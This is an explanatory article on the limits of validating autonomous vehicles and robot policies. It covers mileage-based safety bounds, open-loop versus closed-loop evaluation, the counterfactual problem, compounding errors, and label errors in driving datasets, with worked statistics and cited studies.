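# How simulation and recorded data limit the validation of AI that acts among people and other machines

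## What is tested, and why real trials alone are too few

Validating a machine that acts on its own among people means finding out how often and how badly it will fail where its developer intends to run it. These machines include driverless cars, robot arms that handle objects, and mobile robots that share a floor with people. Developers can try the machine in the real world, study recordings of earlier runs, or use simulation. Real trials provide the most trustworthy evidence but also the scarcest, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from trying to replace them.

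### A merge, step by step

A machine's policy is the program that turns what the machine senses into actions. In driving, engineers often call it the planner. The vehicle or robot under test is called the ego, to distinguish it from the people and machines around it.

Suppose the ego is a driverless car on a motorway slip road, six seconds from the end of its lane. A human driver in the motorway lane is slightly behind it and moving slightly faster. The ego detects that car with its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). The policy estimates the car's position and speed, chooses to go in front, and starts to drift toward the line. The other driver sees this and may ease off, which opens a gap, or speed up, which closes it. That choice depends a good deal on how firmly the ego moved. When the ego senses the scene again a fraction of a second later, what it senses is partly a result of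 its own action. If it had hesitated, the other driver might well have taken that as permission to pass, and the policy would have had to deal with a car alongside and less road left to merge.

The system senses the scene, decides and acts, others respond, and it senses again. At step $t$, the scene is in state $s_t$, the sensors record an observation $o_t$ of it, the policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, and everybody else does $b_t$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $b_t$ depends on the policy's earlier actions. A policy's success rate at merging is therefore specific to particular drivers on particular ramps, and the same code can score differently among more aggressive drivers.

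A log is a recording of a real drive or robot run: the sensor data, the ego's motion and the estimated positions of others. The least demanding test is open-loop evaluation, in which engineers feed logged sensor data to the policy and score its outputs against the log. The next input is always the next recorded moment, whatever the policy chose. In closed-loop evaluation, as in a real drive, the policy's actions change the scene it sees next. Simulators close this loop to varying degrees. In log replay, the ego moves freely while everyone else repeats their recorded motion, so a car behind the ego keeps its recorded speed even if the ego is in its way. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post from Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, likens this to "stepping into a video replay". (Waymo calls the technique open-loop simulation, but it differs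 from open-loop evaluation, where even the ego's path is fixed.) Closing the rest of the loop requires reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the ego, but engineers have to model those responses and the model can be wrong.

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves or scores in simulation and how it does in the real world. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap for robot arms to mismatched lighting and textures and to inaccurate contact physics, including wrong friction coefficients.

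Even a perfect test of every situation leaves open how often each one comes up where the system will operate. That is the exposure distribution, and the overall failure rate is an average weighted by it:

$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of situations of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is the policy's failure rate in them. Say a policy fails in one of every 10,000 merges in dense traffic and one of every million in light traffic. In a city where 20% of merges are dense, it fails about 21 times per million merges. Where 60% are dense, it fails about 60 times per million, with no change to the software.

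### How many miles a clean record needs

The simplest way to measure safety is to drive the car in real traffic and count failures. Suppose the policy fails with probability $F$ on any given mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$, which is approximately $e^{-nF}$ for small $F$. This chance falls to 5% when $nF = -\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. So after $n$ miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%.

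In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. The United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars, the forerunner of Waymo's, drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

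The benchmark has hardly changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. But the first-half rate can be lower than the full-year rate (in 2025 it was 1.05 against 1.10), so the full-year rate is the better benchmark.

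| Benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US deaths, 2025 (NHTSA) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Rhode Island deaths, 2025 (NHTSA) | 0.47 | 637 million |
| New Mexico deaths, 2025 (NHTSA) | 1.59 | 188 million |
| US reported injuries, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 77 | 3.9 million |
| US reported crashes, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 190 | 1.6 million |

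Injuries and crashes are common enough that a test fleet can provide some evidence about their rates within a few million miles. The human benchmark is less reliable for them than for deaths, however, because Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Deaths are rarer, so their rate is harder to measure. Human rates also vary between states, so "as safe as a human driver" means a different rate depending on where the car drives.

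These totals are minimums, because they assume no deaths. A fleet that is truly twice as safe as the 2025 average would have about 1.5 deaths on average over 272 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. One death raises the distance needed to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 572 million. Measuring the death rate itself takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which is some 400 years of driving for their hundred cars. By the same approximation, a fleet whose true rate was 20% below the human rate would need around 5 billion miles before the upper bound on its estimated rate could be expected to fall below the human rate.

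In testing before release, a trained operator usually sits behind the wheel and takes over when a crash looks likely. After each takeover, engineers have to work out what the car would have done if left alone, so part of the evidence from real test drives is a reconstruction.

### Old miles and new software

One company has now driven the distances that nobody could in 2016. Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in August 2026. Its safety data page gives a more exact count of 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, and Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to a Chinese business-news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). If no one had died in those miles, the $3/n$ bound would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles for the August figure, 1.1 for the June count and 1.0 for the October one. These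 bounds are calculated from distance alone and do not describe Waymo's actual crash record. The fleet reached the mileage that Kalra and Paddock called impossible to drive before release, but it did so after release, with passengers on board.

Those miles are weaker evidence about the safety of the next version of the software than the total suggests, because the $3/n$ rule assumes a single failure rate $F$ for all $n$ miles. A new release is a new policy with its own $F$, and the accumulated record bounds something like a mileage-weighted average over every earlier release, in whatever cities and weather the fleet drove in. To count the old miles toward the new version, the developer must assume that it is no worse in the situations that kill people, which is what the developer wants to test.

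The new version's own miles build up slowly by comparison. If an update doubled the death rate from 1.1 to 2.2 per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over the fleet's first 10 million miles with it would be 0.22, and the chance of seeing none would be 80%. Waymo says its cars cover millions of miles a week. At three million a week, a release left unchanged would need about 91 weeks to reach 272 million miles.

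Miles driven before an update can still be useful evidence. If the update changes only how the car pulls over for passengers, the record on motorway merges probably still applies. How safely an engineer can assume this depends on the system's design. Waymo describes moving from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. Retraining a large model can change behaviour unintentionally, which makes it harder to argue that an update affects only what it was meant to change.

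Smaller fleets have driven too few miles to face this problem. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it was unclear whether that included supervised driving. Even if no one had died in 10 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national rate.

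### Twenty trials of a robot arm

Robots that pick up, place and assemble things fail much more often than cars crash, so each trial provides more information. But laboratories run very few trials. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 physical trials. A robot can attempt only one task at a time, and a person often has to reset the objects and record the result.

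Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, a rate of 90%. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 68% to 99%. A policy with a true rate of 68% would score 18 or better one time in forty, and one with a true rate just under 99% would score 18 or worse equally rarely. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that fails nearly one trial in three and with one that fails about one in eighty. Doubling the number of trials narrows the interval only modestly, as 36 successes in 40 give 76% to 97%. Even after 20 successes in 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (the $3/n$ rule, which is a little loose for so small a sample, gives 15%).

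Comparisons between policies are even less reliable with so few trials. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials (90%) and another in 14 (70%), an exact test finds that two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 trials. At five minutes each, including the reset, that is 72 hours of uninterrupted work for one policy on one distribution of tasks.

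The interval applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. Badithela and colleagues define a policy's performance as its average score over a stated distribution of environments that vary in objects, lighting, table textures and starting positions, and their guarantees require trials drawn at random from that distribution. Twenty attempts with one mug under one lamp support a narrow claim about that mug and that lamp. They provide little evidence about performance in a kitchen, where the robot would meet a different distribution of conditions.

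### From a log to a claim

Developers use recordings and simulators in place of real trials that would be impractical to run. A log is easy to reuse and shows how real people behaved, but they were responding to what the ego vehicle did at the time. A simulator can run a merge a million times with a different gap, speed or driver each time, but every response comes from a model.

The volumes are enormous. Waymo puts its simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles. Twenty billion simulated miles without a death would give a $3/n$ bound of 0.015 per 100 million, some 70 times below the human rate, and the bound would be perfectly sound for the simulator's own cars, roads and drivers. More runs shrink the statistical error but leave the reality gap exactly where it was. (That is why Badithela and colleagues keep some real trials in the mix, to measure the simulator's error and correct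 for it.)

Developers commonly combine the two substitutes. They start with a log of the merge and build a simulated scene from its estimated positions, often replacing the recorded driver with a reactive agent. They then run the new policy in the scene and score it, for example by whether it collided or how small the gap became. Finally, they average the scores over many scenes, weighted by the exposure distribution, to arrive at a claim about the real world, such as a crash rate for this release in this city.

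Errors in each step carry over to the next. If the log places the car behind two metres too far back, the simulated gap is two metres too long, the policy merges into it, the merge is scored as clean, and the claimed crash rate is too low. The claimed rate will also be too low if the log is accurate but the simulated driver gives way more readily than real drivers do. Even if both the log and the simulated driver are accurate, the claimed rate can be off by a factor of three if dense traffic makes up 20% of merges in the test set and 60% in the city.

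## Why a recording cannot score an action nobody took

In the log of the merge, the ego vehicle went in front and the driver behind slowed down. Given the same sensor data, a new version of the policy would wait. To score that choice, an engineer needs to know how the driver behind would have responded to a waiting car, and the log has no evidence of that because the ego vehicle did not wait. For each moment, a log holds one action $a_t$, one set of responses $b_t$ and one next state $s_{t+1}$. It lacks the responses and next state that would have followed any other action, which is known as the counterfactual problem.

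Engineers can calculate part of what is missing. They can use a simple vehicle model to work out, with little error, where the ego vehicle would have been two seconds later, given its speed, steering and braking. It is harder to work out what its cameras would have seen from there, because no camera recorded that view. The other driver's behaviour is the hardest to predict, because the recording only shows that person responding to something the new policy would not have done.

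Recording more merges is only a partial solution. A large archive will include merges in which the ego vehicle hesitated, but it probably hesitated for a reason, such as a car closing fast from behind. If hesitant merges end badly more often than firm ones, the cause may be the fast cars rather than the hesitation.

### Distance from the human's path

The usual open-loop test ignores the missing responses and asks how closely the policy imitates the person who drove. An engineer takes one frame of a log and gives the policy the camera images, the ego's speed and a route command such as "left". The policy returns a planned path, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds. The engineer then measures how far each planned position $\hat{p}_t$ lies from the position $p_t$ that the human driver reached at that moment, and averages over the $T$ positions:

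$$\text{average displacement error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

The test then moves to the next frame of the log and continues through thousands of frames. It is popular because it takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time.

Scoring a policy by its distance from the recorded path treats the human's path as the only right answer. If the human merged in front of another car and the policy plans to merge behind it, the two paths may be 15 metres apart after three seconds, so the policy gets a poor score for a safe plan. A path that follows the human's but passes half a metre closer to the next car gets a good score, even though it may scrape that car. Averaging can make this worse. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest average squared error runs into the obstacle.

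One remedy is to have people grade the plans. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a Rater Feedback Score, based on human preferences, among the measures for one of Waymo's public datasets. Such a score can reward more than one good path, but the car still never follows the plan being graded.

So the test also misses what happens after a small mistake. If the policy steers 10 centimetres too far left, the next frame still shows the view from where the human drove, in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the policy would start the next step 10 centimetres off, with a slightly unfamiliar view, and might well drift another 10.

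### How small errors add up

Take a policy that errs with probability 0.001 at each step and drives for 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. If every error lasts a single step, as it does in an open-loop test, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. Now let the first error carry the car into a situation that its training data did not cover, from which it never recovers. The car is then off course at step $t$ if it has erred at any step so far, which has probability $1-0.999^t$. The expected number of steps off course is

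$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9$$

Over a 100-step drive, a policy whose errors accumulate spends an average of about 5 steps in error, compared with 0.1 for a policy with the same open-loop error rate whose errors stay isolated. Doubling the drive to 200 steps doubles the isolated errors to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the accumulated ones, to about 19.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved more generally that a policy trained to copy an expert, with error probability $\epsilon$ per step, can fall behind the expert by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps $H$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as roughly $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$, which is 10 for the policy above. The example reaches only half of that because an error occurs, on average, midway through the drive.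 The same paper shows that no learning algorithm can beat the $H^2$ growth in the worst case, even one that can consult the expert during training.

The worst case is a policy that cannot recover from a mistake. If the policy above recovered in five steps on average, it would spend about 0.5 steps off course instead of 4.9. A policy's performance therefore depends heavily on what it does just after a mistake, but recordings of competent drivers contain few mistakes. In training, developers can fix this with DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They let the learner drive, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers. An open-loop test never reaches the situations that a policy's own mistakes would lead to.

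The same problem arises with robot arms. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that designers often have a robot carry out a longer sequence of planned movements before it consults its policy again, and justify this partly on the grounds that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for judging a new policy from another driver's logs, without a simulator. It gives a logged run more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it than the logged driver was. If the human goes first in 80% of merges of a certain kind and the new policy would do so in 40%, merges in which the human went first count for half ($0.4/0.8$), and those in which the human waited count triple ($0.6/0.2$). The weighted average of the outcomes estimates the new policy's results, and every response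 in the data comes from a real person.

For a run of $H$ decisions the ratios multiply:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

The other road users' behaviour cancels out of the formula because they are equally likely to respond in a given way to a given action, whichever policy took it. But the estimate becomes unreliable over long runs. If the new policy is only 1.2 times as likely as the human to take each logged action, after 100 steps the run's weight is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. A run that the new policy would produce once in a hundred trips would appear in the human's logs about once in eight billion. Almost no archive will contain it, so the estimate will usually leave out something the new policy does regularly. If an archive does contain the run, it will count as much as about 83 million runs with a weight of 1.

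Off-policy evaluation cannot score actions that the logged driver never took, because there is no outcome to reweight. It also fits driving poorly for two other reasons. Each weight is divided by the probability that the human driver would choose the logged action, which nobody knows and engineers have to estimate. And many planners always produce the same path from the same input, which gives nearly every logged run a weight of zero. The method suits systems that choose at random among a few options and whose choices do not affect one another much, such as a website picking which article to show.

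### How well open-loop scores have predicted driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each model's squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a simulated town absent from its training data. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Error on the recordings predicted driving better when the recordings looked more like what an off-course car sees. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they included drives with artificial disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side.

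Two driving models had similar average errors on recorded driving, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment. A large error that lasts one second during a turn barely changes an average over hours of driving.

Five years later, the relation looked negative rather than weak. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan gives each planner two scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how close the planner's path stays to the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures collisions, progress, comfort and rule-keeping in 15-second simulations.

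| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM: fixed rules for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: learned, sees only its lane and its own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with learned corrections beyond two seconds | 84 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

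In the study by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives no information about other vehicles. In one scenario they illustrate, it predicted the human's lane correctly, then extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. IDM drove safely, but its open-loop score fell because it chose a different lane from the human.

I would call the comparison between PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid the most telling if it were not so simple. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes only what comes later, so the change cannot affect how the simulated car drives.

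 The open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84 while the car makes the same manoeuvres.

The last row of the table shows the counterfactual problem from the other side. With the other cars repeating their recorded motion, the human's own path scores 94. With rule-based cars in their place it scores 80, because the path suited the responses that the human actually met. (Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall from 100 to the simulated controller, which sometimes drifts off the path.)

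A policy can get a good open-loop score without any view of the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and route command but no images. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its average error over three seconds was 0.35 metres. Two well-known camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Giving VAD blank images raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, whereas halving its speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres.

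The network without images scored well partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Another reason is probably that the recorded speed already reflects what the human driver saw. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian leaves a falling speed in the log, and a network that continues the trend will predict the next seconds well. When the network itself is driving, no human has started braking, so there is no falling speed to continue. The ranking also changed under a different measure. The network without images planned paths that crossed the road's edge 2.9% of the time, against 1.6% for UniAD.

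Newer planners still show no clear link between distance error and simulated driving scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates both for seven planners. The rank correlation calculated from its table is about −0.14, while the paper prints −0.36. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Open-loop scores may still be useful. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together, along a predictable curve, as models in one family got larger. This relation did not hold across different designs. A developer comparing successive versions of one planner may therefore learn more from open-loop scores than a researcher comparing planners with different designs.

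### Driving the plan for four seconds

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise that keeps the real sensor data but stops using the human's path as the answer. The policy sees one recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simple log replay then moves the ego along the plan and scores the result:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ falls to zero if the ego causes a serious collision, and $DAC$ does if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score zero. The other terms reward a safe time to collision (distance divided by closing speed), comfort and progress. A plan to wait and merge behind that gets 0.7 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.875, so a safe alternative to the recorded action is no longer treated as wrong.

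The simulation cannot measure how errors accumulate, because the policy plans only once. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM to evaluate a driving model, acknowledges this limit. Another limit is that the traffic in a log replay cannot react to the ego vehicle.

Even so, the score correlates with performance in simulated driving far better than distance does. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. With eight planners, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The agreement is also weakest among the best planners, where developers need it most. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM with 91.6 but fifth on Bench2Drive with 66.8, behind two planners it had beaten on NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since Bench2Drive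 penalises slow driving more heavily. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence and advises researchers to report a reactive closed-loop test as well.

### What happens after the plan runs out

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested publicly released planners in a closed-loop version of difficult NAVSIM scenes. The test used 421 eight-second scenarios, and the planners replanned every half second. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average for safety, rule-keeping and comfort.

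The human drivers' recorded motion scored 91.1. The planner DrivoR scored 42.8, although *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that it nears human level on NAVSIM. Training directly on open-loop rewards gave DiffusionDriveV2 a higher NAVSIM score than its predecessor, DiffusionDrive, but it scored lower in closed loop, 29.8 against 43.3. DiffusionDrive also scored higher when rule-based cars replaced the recorded traffic, 45.3 against 31.9.

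The gap between 42.8 and 91.1 overstates the effect of closing the loop. The simulator redraws every camera image with a graphics engine, and planners trained on real photographs process these images less accurately, while the human's recorded motion doesn't depend on images. The reversal between the two DiffusionDrive versions is harder to explain this way because both received the same kind of images, though one version may handle them less well.

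Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison that holds the images fixed. At each step, a planner proposes several candidate paths and picks one using a scorer learned from open-loop data. They replaced that scorer with the simulator's true score and kept the same candidates. The difference in driving scores between the two scorers widened once the simulation ran longer than the four-second plan. Open-loop scores were a reasonable guide to closed-loop scores over four seconds, but the correlation fell sharply in simulations of 8, 12 and 16 seconds.

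Choosing better among the candidate plans recovers much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues corrected for the change in images, rescored the candidates during the drive and kept the old plan unless a new one was better. This raised DiffusionDrive's score from 43.3 to 67.8 without retraining, but one of the two comfort measures fell from 91.6 to 36.2. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the rescoring uses the same safety and comfort measures that make up the final score. The gain also depends on an accurate map and on the estimated speeds of other vehicles.

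### Testing recovery without a full simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a test of recovery to the NAVSIM approach. Before any planner takes the test, they render camera views from positions near the place the human reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. The planner first plans from the real recorded moment, and a simulation follows that plan to its endpoint $\hat{x}$ and gives it a score $s_1$. The planner then plans again from each rendered position $x^i$, earning scores $s_2^i$. Positions close to where its own first plan ended count most:

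$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A planner that drifts a metre to the left thus has to show what it does from a metre to the left. This takes 13 calls to the planner per scene on average, against 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation in nuPlan.

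Across 83 planners, the combined score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. However, those planners received the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't show whether the rendered views are good enough. Cao and colleagues checked that separately with a camera-based planner. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on renderings of the same views, and 44.2 from the slightly displaced positions, so displacement lowered its score much more than rendering did.

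Pseudo-simulation is still weakest in how it models other road users. Its cars follow IDM, the same fixed rules as in Dauner and colleagues' table, and keep strictly to the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians repeat their recorded motion, even when it takes them into the ego's path. Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with real driving, and the 0.89 could not establish one, because nuPlan's reactive cars also follow IDM. The two scores could agree just as closely even if real drivers behaved quite differently.

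## Errors and gaps in recorded data

The tests in the previous section took the logged positions of other road users as true. But software estimated those positions from laser returns and camera images after the drive, often with help from people.

### From laser returns to positions

The first step is to synchronise the sensors by putting them all on one clock and in one set of coordinates. If the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds off the lidar's, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. If a sensor points half a degree away from its assumed direction, a car 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres from its true position.

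Detection software then draws a box around each object it detects in each frame. The laser only reaches the sides that face the ego vehicle, so the software has to infer where the far end of a car is. A car hidden behind a van may get no box. In a replay, a new policy could drive straight through the space where that car was, and the test would register no collision.

Tracking software links each object's boxes from frame to frame into a path. If it confuses two cars, the path jumps from one to the other. Even a correct path jitters, which matters most when an engineer estimates how hard a driver braked. At ten frames a second, independent position errors of 10 centimetres produce speed errors of about 1.4 m/s ($\sqrt{2}\times 0.1/0.1$) and acceleration errors of about 24 m/s² ($\sqrt{6}\times 0.1/0.1^2$), about three times the deceleration of hard braking (about 8 m/s²).

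Developers therefore smooth the paths, and because they do this after the drive, they can use later frames as well as earlier ones. Smoothing removes real events along with the jitter. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, and the software replaces each position with the average over the surrounding second. In the log, the braking peaks at 4 m/s², lasts 1.5 seconds and begins half a second before the driver touched the pedal. (Practical smoothing methods are more refined than a plain average, but they make the same trade.)

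Finally, people or software label each object as a car, a cyclist or something else, and record details such as which traffic light controls its lane. In many datasets, people also draw or correct the boxes.

### A car that moves during the scan

A spinning lidar takes about 0.1 seconds to sweep once around the ego vehicle, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres in that time. The laser may hit the car at any point in the sweep, but datasets usually give all the bounding boxes in a frame the same time stamp. A box fitted to the laser returns therefore shows where the car was when the laser hit it, which may not be where it was at the stated time.

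Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues found this error in two public datasets and one of their own (*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In an example from Argoverse 2, a widely used set of recorded drives, the box matched laser returns from 30 milliseconds after the stated time. That would put a car moving at 30 m/s 0.9 metres too far forward.

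Correcting a box requires the car's speed, but the speed in a log comes from the boxes. Justo Miro and colleagues therefore estimate both together. For each object, their program searches for a series of positions, headings, speeds, turning rates and accelerations. It penalises motion that departs from a constant turning rate and acceleration between frames. It also shifts every laser return to where it would have been at the stated time, and penalises boxes that fit the shifted returns badly. For a car driving straight at speed $v$, a return captured at position $p$, a time $\Delta t$ after the stated time, moves to

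$$\tilde p = p - v\,\Delta t$$

A small extra term favours boxes further from the ego vehicle, because the laser hits the near sides of a car. The search starts from the original labels and tries small changes, taking smaller steps when none improves the fit.

The program ran on ten sequences from each dataset and moved boxes by up to 2.5 metres, though most corrections were much smaller. The corrections along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres in Argoverse 2 and 0.85 metres in MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. The errors grew with the object's speed but not with its distance, so nearby cars, which matter most for safety, had errors as large as distant ones.

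These figures measure disagreement with the corrected boxes, and nobody measured the true positions independently. The corrected boxes contain 18% to 30% more of the shifted laser returns, but the program chose them partly because they contain more. Timing may not explain all of the displacement. In TruckScenes, every return is within 50 milliseconds of the stated time, so an object moving at 30 m/s would shift by at most 1.5 metres, yet three standard deviations of the displacement come to 2.54 metres. The rest presumably comes from other labelling mistakes or the correction itself. The Argoverse 2 sequences used were the fastest in that dataset, so errors in ordinary city driving are probably smaller.

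Relabelling by motion requires the capture time of every laser return, which most driving datasets do not provide, and the current program is too slow to correct a whole dataset.

### When a label error changes the verdict

Suppose the ego merges 6 metres in front of a car closing at 5 m/s. The time to collision is $6/5 = 1.2$ seconds. If the log puts the other car 2.5 metres too far forward, the recorded gap is 3.5 metres and the calculated time to collision is 0.7 seconds. A test that fails anything below one second would wrongly fail this merge. With the opposite error, a merge with a true time of 0.7 seconds could be measured at 1.2 seconds and pass.

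An error of 2.5 metres is an extreme case. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the verdict on this merge would flip in about one in 70 cases with Argoverse 2's standard deviation and about one in eight with TruckScenes's. But the errors in each dataset tend to go in one direction, so they do not cancel out over many merges. In Argoverse 2, the boxes tend to sit too far forward, which makes the gap to a car behind look too short and the gap to a car ahead look too long. In TruckScenes, they tend to sit too far back.

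Label errors also affect the benchmarks that researchers use to compare detection software. Justo Miro and colleagues treated the Argoverse 2 labels as correct, displaced them at random by amounts similar to the errors they had found, and scored a detector called VoxelNeXt against both the original and the displaced labels. Its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That 4.5-point drop is about twice the margin by which VoxelNeXt had originally overtaken an earlier method, FSD (30.5 to 28.2).

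This experiment shows how sensitive the benchmark is, but not what either detector would score on correct labels. A detector trained on boxes that sit too far forward may learn to place its own the same way, and would then score well against labels with the same flaw.

### Mistakes by labellers and by simulators

It is hard to tell from published datasets how common such problems are inside companies. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They sorted the problems into 18 types of incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent data. The problems included unsynchronised sensors, misplaced bounding boxes, omitted rare situations and too many recordings from sunny days.

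Several types of labelling error come from the instructions rather than from the person drawing the box. One labelling specialist argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Another interviewee described a project whose list of object types came from the United States and had no entry for trams. A testing engineer warned that drawing boxes too small makes gaps look larger than they are and can hide a collision.

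The study by Saeeda and colleagues gives no error rates. They dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so their list contains the problems specialists mention often, which may not be the ones that do the most damage. Four practitioners who reviewed the list found it useful as a checklist for tracing failures back to the data.

A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), apparently draws on the same interviews and adds some of the economic causes. To save money, some teams halved the share of labels that a person checks, and misclassifications went unnoticed among the unchecked labels. One interviewee said that repairing such errors cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. Some definitions were also unsettled, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

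Labels in simulated data can also be wrong, even though the simulator stores the position of every object, because the software that writes out the labels can make errors. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, examined the training recordings supplied with Bench2Drive, more than 13,000 drives made in the CARLA simulator. Parked cars had labels in only two of CARLA's towns. Traffic signals with several light boxes had incomplete labels, and many bounding boxes around signs and pedestrians were in the wrong place.

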